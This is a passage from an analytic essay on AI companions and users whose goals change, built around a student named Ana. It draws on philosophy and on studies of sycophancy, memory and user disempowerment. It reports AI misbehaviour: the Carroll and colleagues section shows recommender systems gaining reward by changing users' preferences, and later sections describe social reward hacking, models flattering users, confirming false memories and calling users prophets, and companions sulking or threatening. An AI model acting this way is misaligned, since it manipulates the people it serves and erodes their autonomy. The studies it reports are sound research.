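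Ana's user model probably contains all three kinds of entry. "Enrolled in medical school" will become false if she leaves in July, "wants to finish her degree" is a goal she may have dropped, and "future doctor" is an identity. A companion that updated only the enrolment would keep talking to her as a future doctor taking a break.

### Whether models notice the change

A companion has to detect that Ana has changed before it can decide which version of her to follow. Language models often miss such a change unless the user states it explicitly.

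*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when a fact about a user has expired. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day, and months later says they broke a leg playing basketball. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but a system that then suggests a bike route has failed to account for the injury. The researchers built 400 such cases, had experts check them, and placed each in up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) of other conversation. They then asked models whether the old fact still held, posed a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change. The best model got 55.2% right overall. Models often accepted the outdated assumption when the question contained it, so if a user describes herself in an old way out of habit, the system may well confirm the description.

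Another of their examples shows how a test like this could encourage the opposite mistake. A user says they have got used to life in Portland, and later mentions relentless dry heat and a bark scorpion in their boot. The expected conclusion is that they no longer live in Portland, but they could be on holiday. A companion trained to draw conclusions like this would miss fewer real changes, but it would also infer more changes that hadn't happened.

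Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) studied changed preferences in *HorizonBench*, generating six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. When a life event changed what a user wanted, the user mentioned the event but not the new preference. For example, one user liked Socratic discussion but preferred direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. The models had to choose among five replies, including one that suited the user's current preference and one that suited the old one.

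The best of 25 models scored 52.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. All 25 did worse when the preference had changed, but by only 2.7 percentage points on average. When models answered wrongly, they chose the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if errors were spread evenly. So the low scores mostly reflect how hard the questions were. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without seeing the history.

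In a smaller experiment with 200 of the questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 27% and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58% when they saw only the relevant conversations. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, Astra's score rose by 22 points and Argon's by 11.

The study also gives a reason not to guess. Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks and had them rate six relevant preferences before and after a new experience they had planned. Only 17.5% of these experiences shifted preferences substantially, which meant that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The experiences were probably less significant than leaving medical school. But if the figure is at all typical, a companion that revised its view of someone after every event would usually be wrong.

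Neither study tests whether a system can tell that someone no longer identifies with an accurate record. Probably only the person herself could supply the correct answers for such a test.

### The Russian who expected to change

A companion that knows Ana has changed must still decide whether to act on what she said in January or in June. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) gives a famous example, usually called the Russian nobleman in later discussions. A young man in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that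 if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

Parfit thinks the wife might reasonably feel that this man can't release her, because he isn't the man to whom she made the promise. This depends on Parfit's view of personal identity, in which a person's survival over time consists of connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits, that can be stronger or weaker. When they become weak enough, we may speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians speak of Anglo-Saxon and medieval England.

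Parfit distinguishes this from cases in which something clouds a person's judgement. If a smoker asks a friend never to give her cigarettes, she can't cancel the request by begging for one. Odysseus, tied to the mast, can't cancel his orders while the Sirens are singing. But Parfit writes that most of us believe a person whose judgement is unclouded can always release others from their promises to her.

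Ana's January request resembles the Russian's, but it lacks most of what makes his so strong. He foresaw exactly how he would change and told his wife what to do about it, which Ana never did. He also called his ideals essential to who he was, while Ana may have wanted little more than help with revision, and his change took many years, compared with her five months.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the original case conflicts with Parfit's view that people can bind only themselves by promising. If the middle-aged man can't release his wife from her promise because he is a different self, then the young man had no right to sign away that other self's land. One could reply that the young man is disposing of his property before anyone inherits it, as people do when they write a will. This reply doesn't help Ana's companion, because Ana's working life isn't property that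 she could give away in January.

The January request therefore has little power to bind Ana. If she is still the same person in June, she can release the companion from it, and if she has changed so much that she counts as somebody else, the earlier Ana had no authority over her. The companion could still claim that something is clouding her judgement, but it has little evidence for that.

Beck also points out that the wife will have changed over the years, which may weaken her obligation to keep the promise. An AI companion can change much faster, because its provider may replace the underlying model overnight.

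### Dworkin and Dresser on advance directives

Doctors sometimes treat patients who can no longer make their own decisions. An advance directive is a document in which people say how they want to be treated if this happens to them. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) and the law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed about how much authority these documents should have.

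Much of the debate concerns Margo, a real patient who had Alzheimer's disease and seemed very happy. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* explains that Dworkin imagined she had signed a document, while still competent, refusing treatment for any other serious disease if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now caught pneumonia, antibiotics would probably cure it.

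Dworkin would follow the document. He argues that respect for a person's autonomy extends to choices she made while she still could, which is called precedent autonomy. He also argues that following the document would be better for Margo. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes his distinction between experiential interests, which concern what life is like from moment to moment, and critical interests, which concern the plans and goals that shape a life. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but Dworkin holds that her critical interests survive as she once understood them and matter more than her present enjoyment.

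Dresser thinks the doctors should assess Margo's current interests. Dignity and privacy mattered to the woman who signed the document, but they may no longer affect how well Margo's life is going, and withholding treatment could harm her badly. In *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), Dresser also argues that directives should have limited power because deciding in advance has shortcomings.

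Ana's case is easier because both positions favour what she says in June. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, even Dworkin gives the earlier self authority only when the person has lost the capacity for autonomy altogether, not just the ability to make a complicated decision. By autonomy he means the ability to act from genuine preference, character, conviction or a sense of self. Agnieszka Jaworska gives the present person more protection, since she holds that a patient who still values her family keeps her authority even if she is too confused to act on that value without help. Ana can value music and apply for a course even when she is tired.

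### What a companion may enforce

Some people know that their judgement is impaired at times. During a manic episode, someone with bipolar disorder may refuse treatment that she would want at any other time. A self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, lets her consent in advance to compulsory treatment in a crisis. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients draw up these directives with their treatment team and can't revoke them in the circumstances they cover.

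The Netherlands has had legal rules for self-binding directives since 2008, but according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, very few people complete one. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* identifies the main concern as how to be certain that a person's capacity is impaired when clinicians override her. The model proposed in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* allows clinicians to enforce a directive only if an assessment supports doing so.

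A companion has no comparable way of assessing capacity. It can't examine anyone or call in a colleague, so a precommitment (an instruction given now to bind one's own later choices) shouldn't depend on its opinion of the user's state of mind. Some of the safeguards listed in *The Noncompliant Patient in Psychiatry* do carry over. The patient should take the initiative, the contract should run for a limited time, and she should be able to revoke it except during a relapse as the contract defines it. For a companion, that suggests three conditions:

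1. **The instruction is explicit.** The user has said that the companion should refuse or delay something she may later ask for. The system hasn't inferred this from a general ambition.
2. **It is limited in scope and time.** It names the behaviour and has an end date.
3. **She can revoke it by a procedure she knew about when she gave it.** The procedure works whatever the companion concludes about her mood.

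Ana's January request barely meets the first condition. It fails the second because it was open-ended, and the third because she agreed no way out. This instruction would meet all three:

"Until my exams finish on 20 June, if I ask you after eleven at night to cancel the next morning's revision, wait until I ask again at breakfast. If I want to end this arrangement, I'll tell you on two days running."

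If Ana then writes at midnight that she can't face the morning, the companion is allowed to leave the session in her calendar until breakfast, but not to hold back her withdrawal form, which the instruction doesn't mention.

A precommitment that she can revoke can still be useful if revoking it takes two days. Odysseus would have steered for the rocks if he could have freed himself by asking twice, but the urge to skip revision has usually passed by the next day, whereas a decision to change career normally lasts longer. The two-day procedure would therefore filter out most of the urges and delay a real decision only slightly.

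Withholding help is also different from getting in the way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to ignore that and order some. Her instruction has no end date, so it fails the second condition. Even if it had one, the assistant should at most decline to place the order. Alice could still walk to the restaurant, and blocking her bank card to stop her would require a separate, much clearer instruction.

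### Choosing for someone who doesn't exist yet

Ana's January request has a weakness that better drafting can't fix, because she didn't know then what it is like to be a doctor, and she still doesn't know in June.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it and changes what they care about. Becoming a parent is her standard example. People often make big decisions by imagining the life each option would lead to and asking which they would prefer. Paul argues that this method fails for transformative choices, because people can't imagine the new life accurately and the person who will live it may have different preferences. She suggests that they can choose instead by asking whether they want to find out who they would become.

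Ana could ask working doctors and musicians what their lives are like, and a companion could help her find some. She would learn what people in those jobs tend to say, but she still wouldn't know whether to judge by her present values or by the values the job would give her.

Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, proposes in outline that a person deciding now should use a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. Suppose Ana could rate how much each of her selves values something from 0 to 10.

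| | Ana now | The person she would become | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in medicine | 2 | 8 (the doctor) | 5 |
| Leave for music | 8 | 6 (the musician) | 7 |

Ana's present values favour leaving, which she rates at 8, over staying, which she rates at 2. The values she would have later favour staying, since as a doctor she would rate her life at 8 and as a musician only at 6. The simple average favours leaving by 7 to 5. The ratings are the same each time, so whoever chooses the standard determines the answer, as with idealised preferences.

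The weights matter as well. If *w* is the share of the decision that goes to Ana now, and the rest goes to her future self, then:

- staying scores 2*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 6*w*
- leaving scores 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 2*w*

The two are equal when *w* is one quarter. Staying is better only if the future self counts for more than three times as much as the present one. Counting every year of her life equally would easily favor staying, because forty working years outweigh this one. Giving less weight to selves she is less connected to, in the spirit of Parfit, could reverse that result.

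Counting past selves can also change the answer. If Ana in January would have rated staying 9 and leaving 2, and all three selves count equally, staying wins by an average of 6.3 to 5.3. A companion that retrieves her January request and quietly gives it a third of the weight has therefore determined the result, even though no one at the provider may have thought about weights.

Comparing the doctor's 8 with the musician's 6 also assumes that both ratings are on the same scale, although people with different values would have given them. The doctor may rate her life higher just because she is easier to please, even if it is no better.

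### When the companion can change the scores

So far, the ratings in the example have been fixed, but a companion that talks to Ana every evening may be able to change them. Carroll and colleagues modeled what happens when it can.

In the standard model of a system that learns from rewards, the system acts, the situation changes, and a fixed function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a term for the person, θ, which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Different versions of her can give the same event different scores, and the system's actions can change which version she is. Someone then has to decide whose scores count. One natural choice is to let the person score each moment as she is at that moment:

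U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

sₜ is the situation at step *t*, aₜ is what the system does, sₜ₊₁ is the resulting situation, and θₜ is the person at that step. R is the score she gives, and the system tries to maximize the total, U.

In the researchers' example, Bob doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one, because he still dislikes them. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so the system gains 100 points for each one after that. From the third step on, its total score is higher than if it had left Bob alone.

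Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple setting with two sets of preferences and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person would on average give higher scores than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always score best by changing her.

Scoring everything by the person's final approval makes this worse, because it ignores her earlier self's objections. If a provider trained Ana's companion on how satisfied users say they are after a year, the companion would score better by steering her towards medicine, which she rates at 2 now but would then rate at 8. It could score even better by lowering her standards until she gave a 10 to whatever life she had. This could happen without anyone planning it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour led to high ratings.

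Going by a person's initial preferences doesn't avoid the problem. The companion can keep steering Ana back towards medicine long after she has changed her mind. It can also change the person it serves. In an example the researchers adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him one even though he was miserable.

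The paper compares eight standards, including the preferences a person would have developed without the system. It finds that each either rewards influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use. The results come from small invented examples in which the researchers assume they know exactly what people want and how it changes. They argue that training chatbots on human ratings resembles scoring by final approval, which would lead one to expect chatbots to flatter users. But that comparison depends on simplifications, and comparing two replies as a rater is very different from looking back on a year as a user. The model shows what a certain way of scoring would reward, but finding out whether companions change people like this requires observing real users.

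### Immediate wishes and long-term benefit

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that these problems probably become more serious when users feel they have a relationship with the system. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, and they may want to please a companion or feel indebted to it. The relationship therefore affects both what the user wants and how she judges whether she is getting it. Kirk and colleagues use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting a system to a person's goals while taking this mutual influence into account. They use "social reward hacking" to describe a system using social cues to shape users in ways that raise its short-term score, such as conversation length or ratings, but harm their long-term well-being.

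One dilemma they describe is between present and future selves. Should a companion give people what they want now, or challenge them if that would benefit them in the long run, and how much should later well-being count? They don't propose a formula, but they suggest that a companion might sometimes make its own help less convenient so that users keep their skills, or use evidence and argument to encourage users to change their behaviour, if the user has asked for that.

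The companion should challenge Ana only if she has asked it to. In January she invited it to challenge her about medicine, and in June she seems to have withdrawn the invitation. The companion can't restore it by appealing to her long-term benefit. The dilemma is easiest when the present and future selves share a goal, as with someone who wants to be fit and also wants to stay in bed. Ana's case is harder because she has two possible futures, and in each she would have a different idea of what was good for her.

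The most cautious of Carroll and colleagues' eight standards would at least stop the companion from choosing between those futures. It permits a course of action only if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The companion could find out whether the university allows a year's interruption, or put Ana in touch with a junior doctor and a working musician. The present Ana, the later doctor and the later musician could all welcome either step. Hiding the music courses would fail the standard because the present Ana would object.

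Carroll and colleagues concede that in many situations only doing nothing would pass. Doing nothing might not be neutral for Ana. If she has asked the companion to send her withdrawal form by the end of June, and it doesn't because the doctor she would later become might object, she stays enrolled, which is what she wanted in January.

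## How a companion's interpretation can change the person

In Carroll and colleagues' model, a system changes people's preferences through what it shows them or does for them. A companion can also change someone by telling her what she is like. If she believes it, she may start to behave accordingly, and her behavior will then confirm the companion's description.

### How a guess becomes a fact

The inferred record that Ana doubts herself under pressure, which she has never seen, could come true in four steps.

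1. The companion describes her. In February Ana writes that she is dreading an anatomy test, and it replies, "You tend to doubt yourself under pressure."
2. She adopts the description. It sounds perceptive, and it is kinder than "You haven't revised." Before the next test she notices her nerves and thinks of them as self-doubt.
3. Later conversation confirms it. In April she writes, "I'm doing my self-doubt thing again."
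4. The record hardens. The software saves her sentence as a stated record and merges it with the old inferred one. The line now seems to have Ana's own word behind it, so the companion relies on it more and brings it up more often.

This can happen without any technical fault. GAIA's rule of accepting only the user's own statements as evidence wouldn't break the loop, because by April Ana is making the statement herself. The software would also have to record that the phrase came from the companion and give less weight to her later statements that repeat it. Its evidence is also skewed, because Ana writes on nights when she is nervous but has no reason to open the app when she walks calmly into an exam.

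A person can be right to adopt someone else's description. The women who took up Carmita Wood's case recognised their own experience in a new term, and Ana may recognise something that was already true of her. One rough test is whether the description fits events from before the companion offered it. If her sister remembers her tearing up school essays the night before they were due, the companion probably noticed something real. The description may have helped to cause the behaviour if it fits only later events. Ana's own memory is unreliable here, since she may misremember her past attitudes, as the people in Bem and McConnell's essay experiment did.

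The philosopher Ian Hacking called this kind of interaction a "looping effect". People, unlike quarks, often react to being classified. One of his main examples is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in North America from the 1970s, patients learned to understand themselves through it, some developed symptoms that earlier patients hadn't shown, and clinicians revised their picture of the disorder. Hacking was writing about kinds of people recognized by institutions and experts, whereas the line about self-doubt concerns one student. His loops also continue because people who change under a classification can force the experts to revise it, but Ana can hardly force a revision of a record she hasn't seen.

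How worrying this is depends partly on what a self is. *The Intercepted Self*, by Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, gives a relational account in which a self keeps forming through dealings with parents, friends, colleagues and tools, and a person's preferences arise from this process. On this account, a wrong description of Ana could affect who she becomes, whereas it would only be an error if her character were fixed. The paper cites research showing that behaviour can form preferences as well as express them, so eating what an assistant predicts you will like may be part of how you come to like it.

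They see two ways such predictions could interfere. A personalised system could keep feeding someone's existing preferences back to her, making her more predictable and making it harder for her to realise that she wants something else. Or it could exploit people's shifting desires to find new ways to hold her attention. They suspect that commercial incentives favour a mixture of the two. In Ana's case, the first approach would keep steering her towards becoming a doctor, and the second would encourage whichever dream made her write the most. The paper is a short philosophical discussion of where the technology may lead, and it measures neither effect.

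If the relational account is right that everyone becomes who they are through others, Ana can't object to the companion merely because it has influenced her. She would have to say what is wrong with this particular influence, some of which may be good for her.

### Help with seeing oneself

In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger summarises her journal article *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026). She writes about self-conceptions, the pictures of themselves that people use to plan their lives and relate to others. She finds three ways companions can help.

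Conversations with a companion are all about the user, so they can prompt her to reflect, much as a diary does. She may also find it easier to tell a companion than a friend about something embarrassing, traumatic or just repetitive. Talking this way can reveal inconsistencies and self-deception.

They can offer affirmation, which may give an insecure person a more confident view of herself.

They also let people try out sides of themselves that they would be uncomfortable showing to others, play an idealised version of themselves or pretend to be someone else, without fear of judgement. Ana could spend an evening talking as a working musician to see how it feels before she tells her parents anything.

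There is some evidence that people use companions for this. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) surveyed 344 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters. Bhat placed 89.5% of them under the theme "Mirrors of Selfhood" because they treated the characters as reflections of their own inner states and looked to them for validation, intimacy or affirmation of who they were. One wrote that no one else "can reflect back to me this part of me". Another said that a character was the only one who used the name they wanted. Using that name respected the user's first-person authority.

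Use that feels like growth can also become compulsive. Bhat found the feeling that user and character were growing together in 84.5% of the same responses, and signs of compulsive use in 77%. Some people said the characters had helped them open up, while others had given up trying to talk to real people.

The percentages are weak evidence about Character.AI's users in general. Bhat recruited volunteers in January 2025 from two Reddit forums, one of them for people trying to recover from using the app. Bhat also collected no demographic details such as age, coded the answers alone, and calls the results hypothesis-generating. The results do suggest that the loop often starts with the user, who brings an identity that the character then confirms. This is less intrusive than a label the companion made up, but it leaves the user without anyone to question that identity.

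Leuenberger sees this as a serious risk. Companions tend not to respond to cruelty with the anger or resistance it deserves, so a user who bullies one may conclude that her behavior is fine. A companion also knows only what the user chooses to share. It can't watch her with other people or ask them about her, so it is poorly suited to correcting self-deception.

This is consistent with her first benefit because the two claims concern different mistakes. A companion can catch conflicts within a person's story much better than conflicts between the story and her life. If Ana writes in March that she practises every day and in April that she hasn't touched her keyboard for weeks, the companion can point out that both can't be true. If she says she is the most reliable member of the band when the others are actually sick of waiting for her, the companion will never find out unless she mentions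 it.

Leuenberger also notes that users depend on a third party for part of their identity. Luka, the company behind Replika, released updates that changed its chatbot's "personality", and some users described the changes as heartbreaking. She suggests reducing the first risk by letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. That would help people who want more criticism, but those who most need it may be the least likely to turn the setting down.

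### A partner who always gives way

Too much agreement might also harm people's ability to reason about their own lives, however they come to see themselves. Rini (2023), in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, develops this worry from Immanuel Kant's philosophy and Jean Piaget's psychology.

1. Autonomous people govern their choices by reasons.
2. They can do so only within shared practices, in which they make demands on one another and accept limits in return.
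3. A chatbot seems to take part in these practices, because it can offer reasons and respond to corrections. But its makers design it to obey users and avoid offending them.
4. So it gives people practice at ordering about something that resembles a person.
5. As chatbots take up a growing share of our conversations, this habit gradually weakens our self-control.

Rini calls such systems autonomy traps. The user falls into one by giving orders, even if the companion never interprets or steers her. Suppose the companion asks Ana how she will pay the rent in August, she types, "Stop asking and be excited for me," and it complies. She has won an argument about her own life without giving a reason, and she could win every such argument the same way.

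The fifth step is a prediction that the first four don't guarantee. People order dogs and video-game characters around without obvious damage to their own self-control. Rini could fairly answer that dogs don't appear to exchange reasons with us, but we still wouldn't know how much that appearance matters to someone who knows she is talking to software. Companions also don't always give way, and some of those in Chen and Hiniker's interviews sulked, pleaded and made threats.

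Rini's remedy is to treat chatbots as if they were autonomous persons, even while believing they are mindless. This might keep people in the habit of giving reasons, but it could worsen the loop in which a companion's descriptions shape the person they describe. Ana would do well to take "You tend to doubt yourself under pressure" as a program's guess, which will be harder if she has trained herself to treat the program as a person with a view of her. Perhaps users could owe a companion courtesy and reasons without giving its opinions of them any special weight.

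### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

Leuenberger and Rini both assume that companions are agreeable. Researchers have tested whether stored information about the user makes language models more agreeable.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American college students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, during which each sent an average of 90 messages. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice, with and without these chat histories, and used another model to judge whether each reply attributed any fault to the user. They adapted the test from earlier work based on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

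A memory profile, in effect a condensed user model, was linked to a 45% rise in agreement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five. Llama became 25% more agreeable when it had the students' actual conversations, but also 15% more agreeable after invented conversations unrelated to them. Part of the effect may therefore come simply from having a long conversation, and GPT 5.1's result suggests that the effect isn't inevitable.

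*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a larger comparison, tested 14 models by placing a matching profile of an invented user directly before a question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by about 7 percentage points on average. The effect shrank when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the question. The paper recommends that memory systems leave profiles out, or summarise them differently, when the user needs correcting. A companion could do this fairly easily, for example by drafting an answer to "Was I unfair to my sister?" without the entries that describe Ana as considerate.

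A companion that knows its user well may make the problem worse by mirroring the user's views more closely. Jain and colleagues also had the students rate political explanations from two of the models. When a model had correctly worked out a student's politics, its explanations moved towards that student's views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. There was no such shift when the model couldn't work them out.

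A companion can also agree with a user's false memories. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for conversational agents with memory, includes what it calls memory-level sycophancy, in which the model confirms a memory that isn't in its store. Ana might write in June, "Remember when I told you I never wanted to be a doctor?" If that conversation never took place and the companion says yes, its answer reinforces her false memory.

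These findings make the third step of the loop more plausible, since a model that has a profile of Ana is more likely to agree when she repeats its description of her. But the same tendency could also break the loop, because if she rejects the description, an agreeable model should accept her correction in its reply, though the old entry may stay in storage.

All of these experiments measured what models wrote, so they don't show whether those replies change a person. A study by Cheng and colleagues, which *Who's in Charge?* cites, comes closer. It found that people who had discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to try to repair the relationship.

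### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) examined 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders don't have. Others therefore can't repeat the analysis on the same conversations, but its prompts and rating scales are public so that other companies can run the same test.

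The paper calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In its example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking the economy above nature. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

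A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for these distortions. A doctor has this potential even if she never misuses her position, because she controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what he understands about his own health. A high rating therefore means that a conversation could plausibly have distorted something, whether or not it did.

| What the conversation might distort | What counts as severe | Most common way it arose |
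|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes information up | The AI agreed with what the user already thought |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | The AI passed verdicts on people's characters |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | The AI wrote complete scripts for the user to follow |

One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest none, mild, moderate or severe. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because rating a severe case moderate counts as a success. The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

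Severe potential was rare, appearing in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300) for beliefs and in even fewer for the other two kinds. But these averages include programming, which made up about 40% of use and carried little risk. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind. That figure is probably a better guide to companions, though Claude's users and behaviour may differ from those of a dedicated companion app. The rate also rose with users' attachment to the AI and with how far they treated it as an authority.

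In the conversations that might distort beliefs, the usual pattern resembled the loop. Users asked for confirmation, the AI gave it, and they built on what it had confirmed. These beliefs were often about the users themselves, and in some severe cases the AI told people that they were prophets or divine beings. Users hardly ever tested these ideas against reality, and most such conversations escalated. Conversations about values and actions tended to stay at the same intensity, and people came back for another verdict or script.

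Some users behaved much as Rini feared, insisting that the AI call them "Master" and obey. The researchers had been looking for people who submitted to the AI, and their classifier picked up these cases by mistake, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

The researchers also found signs that a distortion had actually happened, for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%. Some people had sent messages that the AI wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases for value judgements in this sample. They could detect a distortion only if the user said something revealing in the same conversation, so they regard these figures as a lower bound. The figures for potential distortion may be too high, since someone who asks for help with a difficult message may be entirely happy with the result. The researchers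 accept that deferring to an AI isn't harmful in itself.

The researchers looked for a trend in a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over the year, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain it, because the rate also rose within those topics. Perhaps more vulnerable people had started leaving ratings, or users had become more willing to confide. The researchers say they can't attribute the rise to a single cause.

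Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. Approval was still above average where people had apparently come to believe something false, but well below average where they had apparently acted or judged against their own values. The most likely explanation is that people dislike being led astray when they notice it, and false beliefs are the hardest to notice. The ratings don't prove that users prefer distortion, though, because users rated whole conversations and had no alternative reply to compare.

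Training on such ratings would be risky, for the reasons Carroll and colleagues' model shows. The Claude study tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible replies during training, on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over the user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest neither raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers by much.

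This evidence can't show whether Ana's self-image would change between January and June, because the study examined each conversation separately and didn't follow anyone over time. A description that someone gradually adopts over five months might look harmless in each conversation. To detect such a change, researchers would have to track the same people for months, compare them with people whose companions kept no profile, and ask both users and their friends what had changed.

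### Friends shape us too

A defender of companions could say none of this is new. Friends tell Ana what she is like, she believes some of it, and their stories about her become more fixed over time. Families are often worse, and may still treat a thirty-year-old as the shy one.

One difference is reciprocity. Ana can tell a friend what he is like in return, and she learns about herself from what he needs. If she forgets his birthday and he is hurt, she learns she is less thoughtful than she believed. Shi (2026), in *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, argues that companions make no such demands, and that people who get used to this may come to find human company tiring by comparison. Shi's paper is conceptual and mainly concerns older adults, so this is still a hypothesis. Influence can also be good without reciprocity. Therapists and teachers change how people see themselves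 without asking for the same in return, but they have training and professional duties, and their clients and students have someone to complain to.

Friends also know things about Ana that she didn't tell them. One who has seen her on stage can disagree when she calls herself timid. A companion builds its picture mostly from what she says, and Schiller and colleagues note that an assistant has no position of its own from which to see her. Its agreement with her about herself therefore adds little evidence. Access to her calendar would help, because it would show the companion that she never missed a rehearsal. But the companion still wouldn't know how she played, and she would have given up more of her privacy.

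A popular model also talks to millions of people, whereas a friend with a pet theory about people can apply it to only a few dozen. If the model tends to explain students' worries as self-doubt, many students may start to describe themselves that way, and later models may learn from what they write. That would be much closer to Hacking's original loops, with the model in the role of the experts. Horoscopes and self-help books also reach millions, but anyone can read and criticise them, whereas a companion describes each user in private. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists a decline in the share of social influence that comes from other humans as one possible harm, and presents its causal claims as hypotheses for others to test.

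A companion is also controlled by a company, whereas a friend, even one with bad motives, is not. The company can change how its companion describes people, and it may have reason to favour descriptions that keep them talking, even if it never sets out to manipulate anyone for profit. Lange (2026) argues that this arrangement makes reconciliation impossible when trust breaks down, because the agent who acted is not the entity the user talks to. If a friend wrongly calls Ana fragile, she can confront him. If an update makes her companion treat her as fragile, the companion can apologise, but the people who made the change aren't part of the conversation.

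Independent knowledge of Ana probably matters most for the loop itself. A wrong description persists if nothing contradicts it, and people who see her elsewhere are most likely to contradict it. A companion can't supply that knowledge, but it can avoid replacing the people who have it. After telling Ana that she seems to doubt herself under pressure, it could add that it has only seen her on bad nights and suggest that she ask her sister or the band.

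## Inferring distress, dependence or age and acting on it

When a companion isn't sure what Ana is like, it can usually refer her to people who know her better. But if she wrote one night that she saw no reason to wake up tomorrow, few of us would want it to do only that. Providers and lawmakers increasingly expect companions to notice when a user may be suicidal, too attached to the software or too young for it, and to act when they do.

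Such protective measures are the hardest test for the arguments so far, because the system has to put a person into a category and she may reply that she doesn't belong in it. Ana could say that the sentence was a line from a song she is writing. If the companion always believed such replies, it would fail people who hide how bad things are, but if it never believed them, nothing Ana said could change how it classified her.

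### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

OpenAI began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the system estimates a user's age from how long her account has existed, when she is usually active, how she uses the account over time and what age she has given. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in late 2026, also lists the general topics she talks about. The estimate can override the date of birth she entered. It can also change, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to the more restricted version.

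Since August that version has been ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also tries to recognise when a teenager is taking a shortcut with homework, and redirects them to guided study. Suppose Ana is 22 and writes mostly at night, about exams and her parents. If the system mistook her for a schoolgirl, it might respond to a request for a quick summary of how kidneys work with a series of questions. Her companion might also lose its affectionate tone.

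Adults whose accounts OpenAI has moved to teen protections can contest the decision. OpenAI emails people when it moves their accounts and prompts them to verify their age. They can see their age category in the settings but can't edit their date of birth there. To prove that they are adults, they give a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. In Italy, Persona may ask for both. Persona deletes the material within seven days, and OpenAI never receives it. After a successful check, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that person's age.

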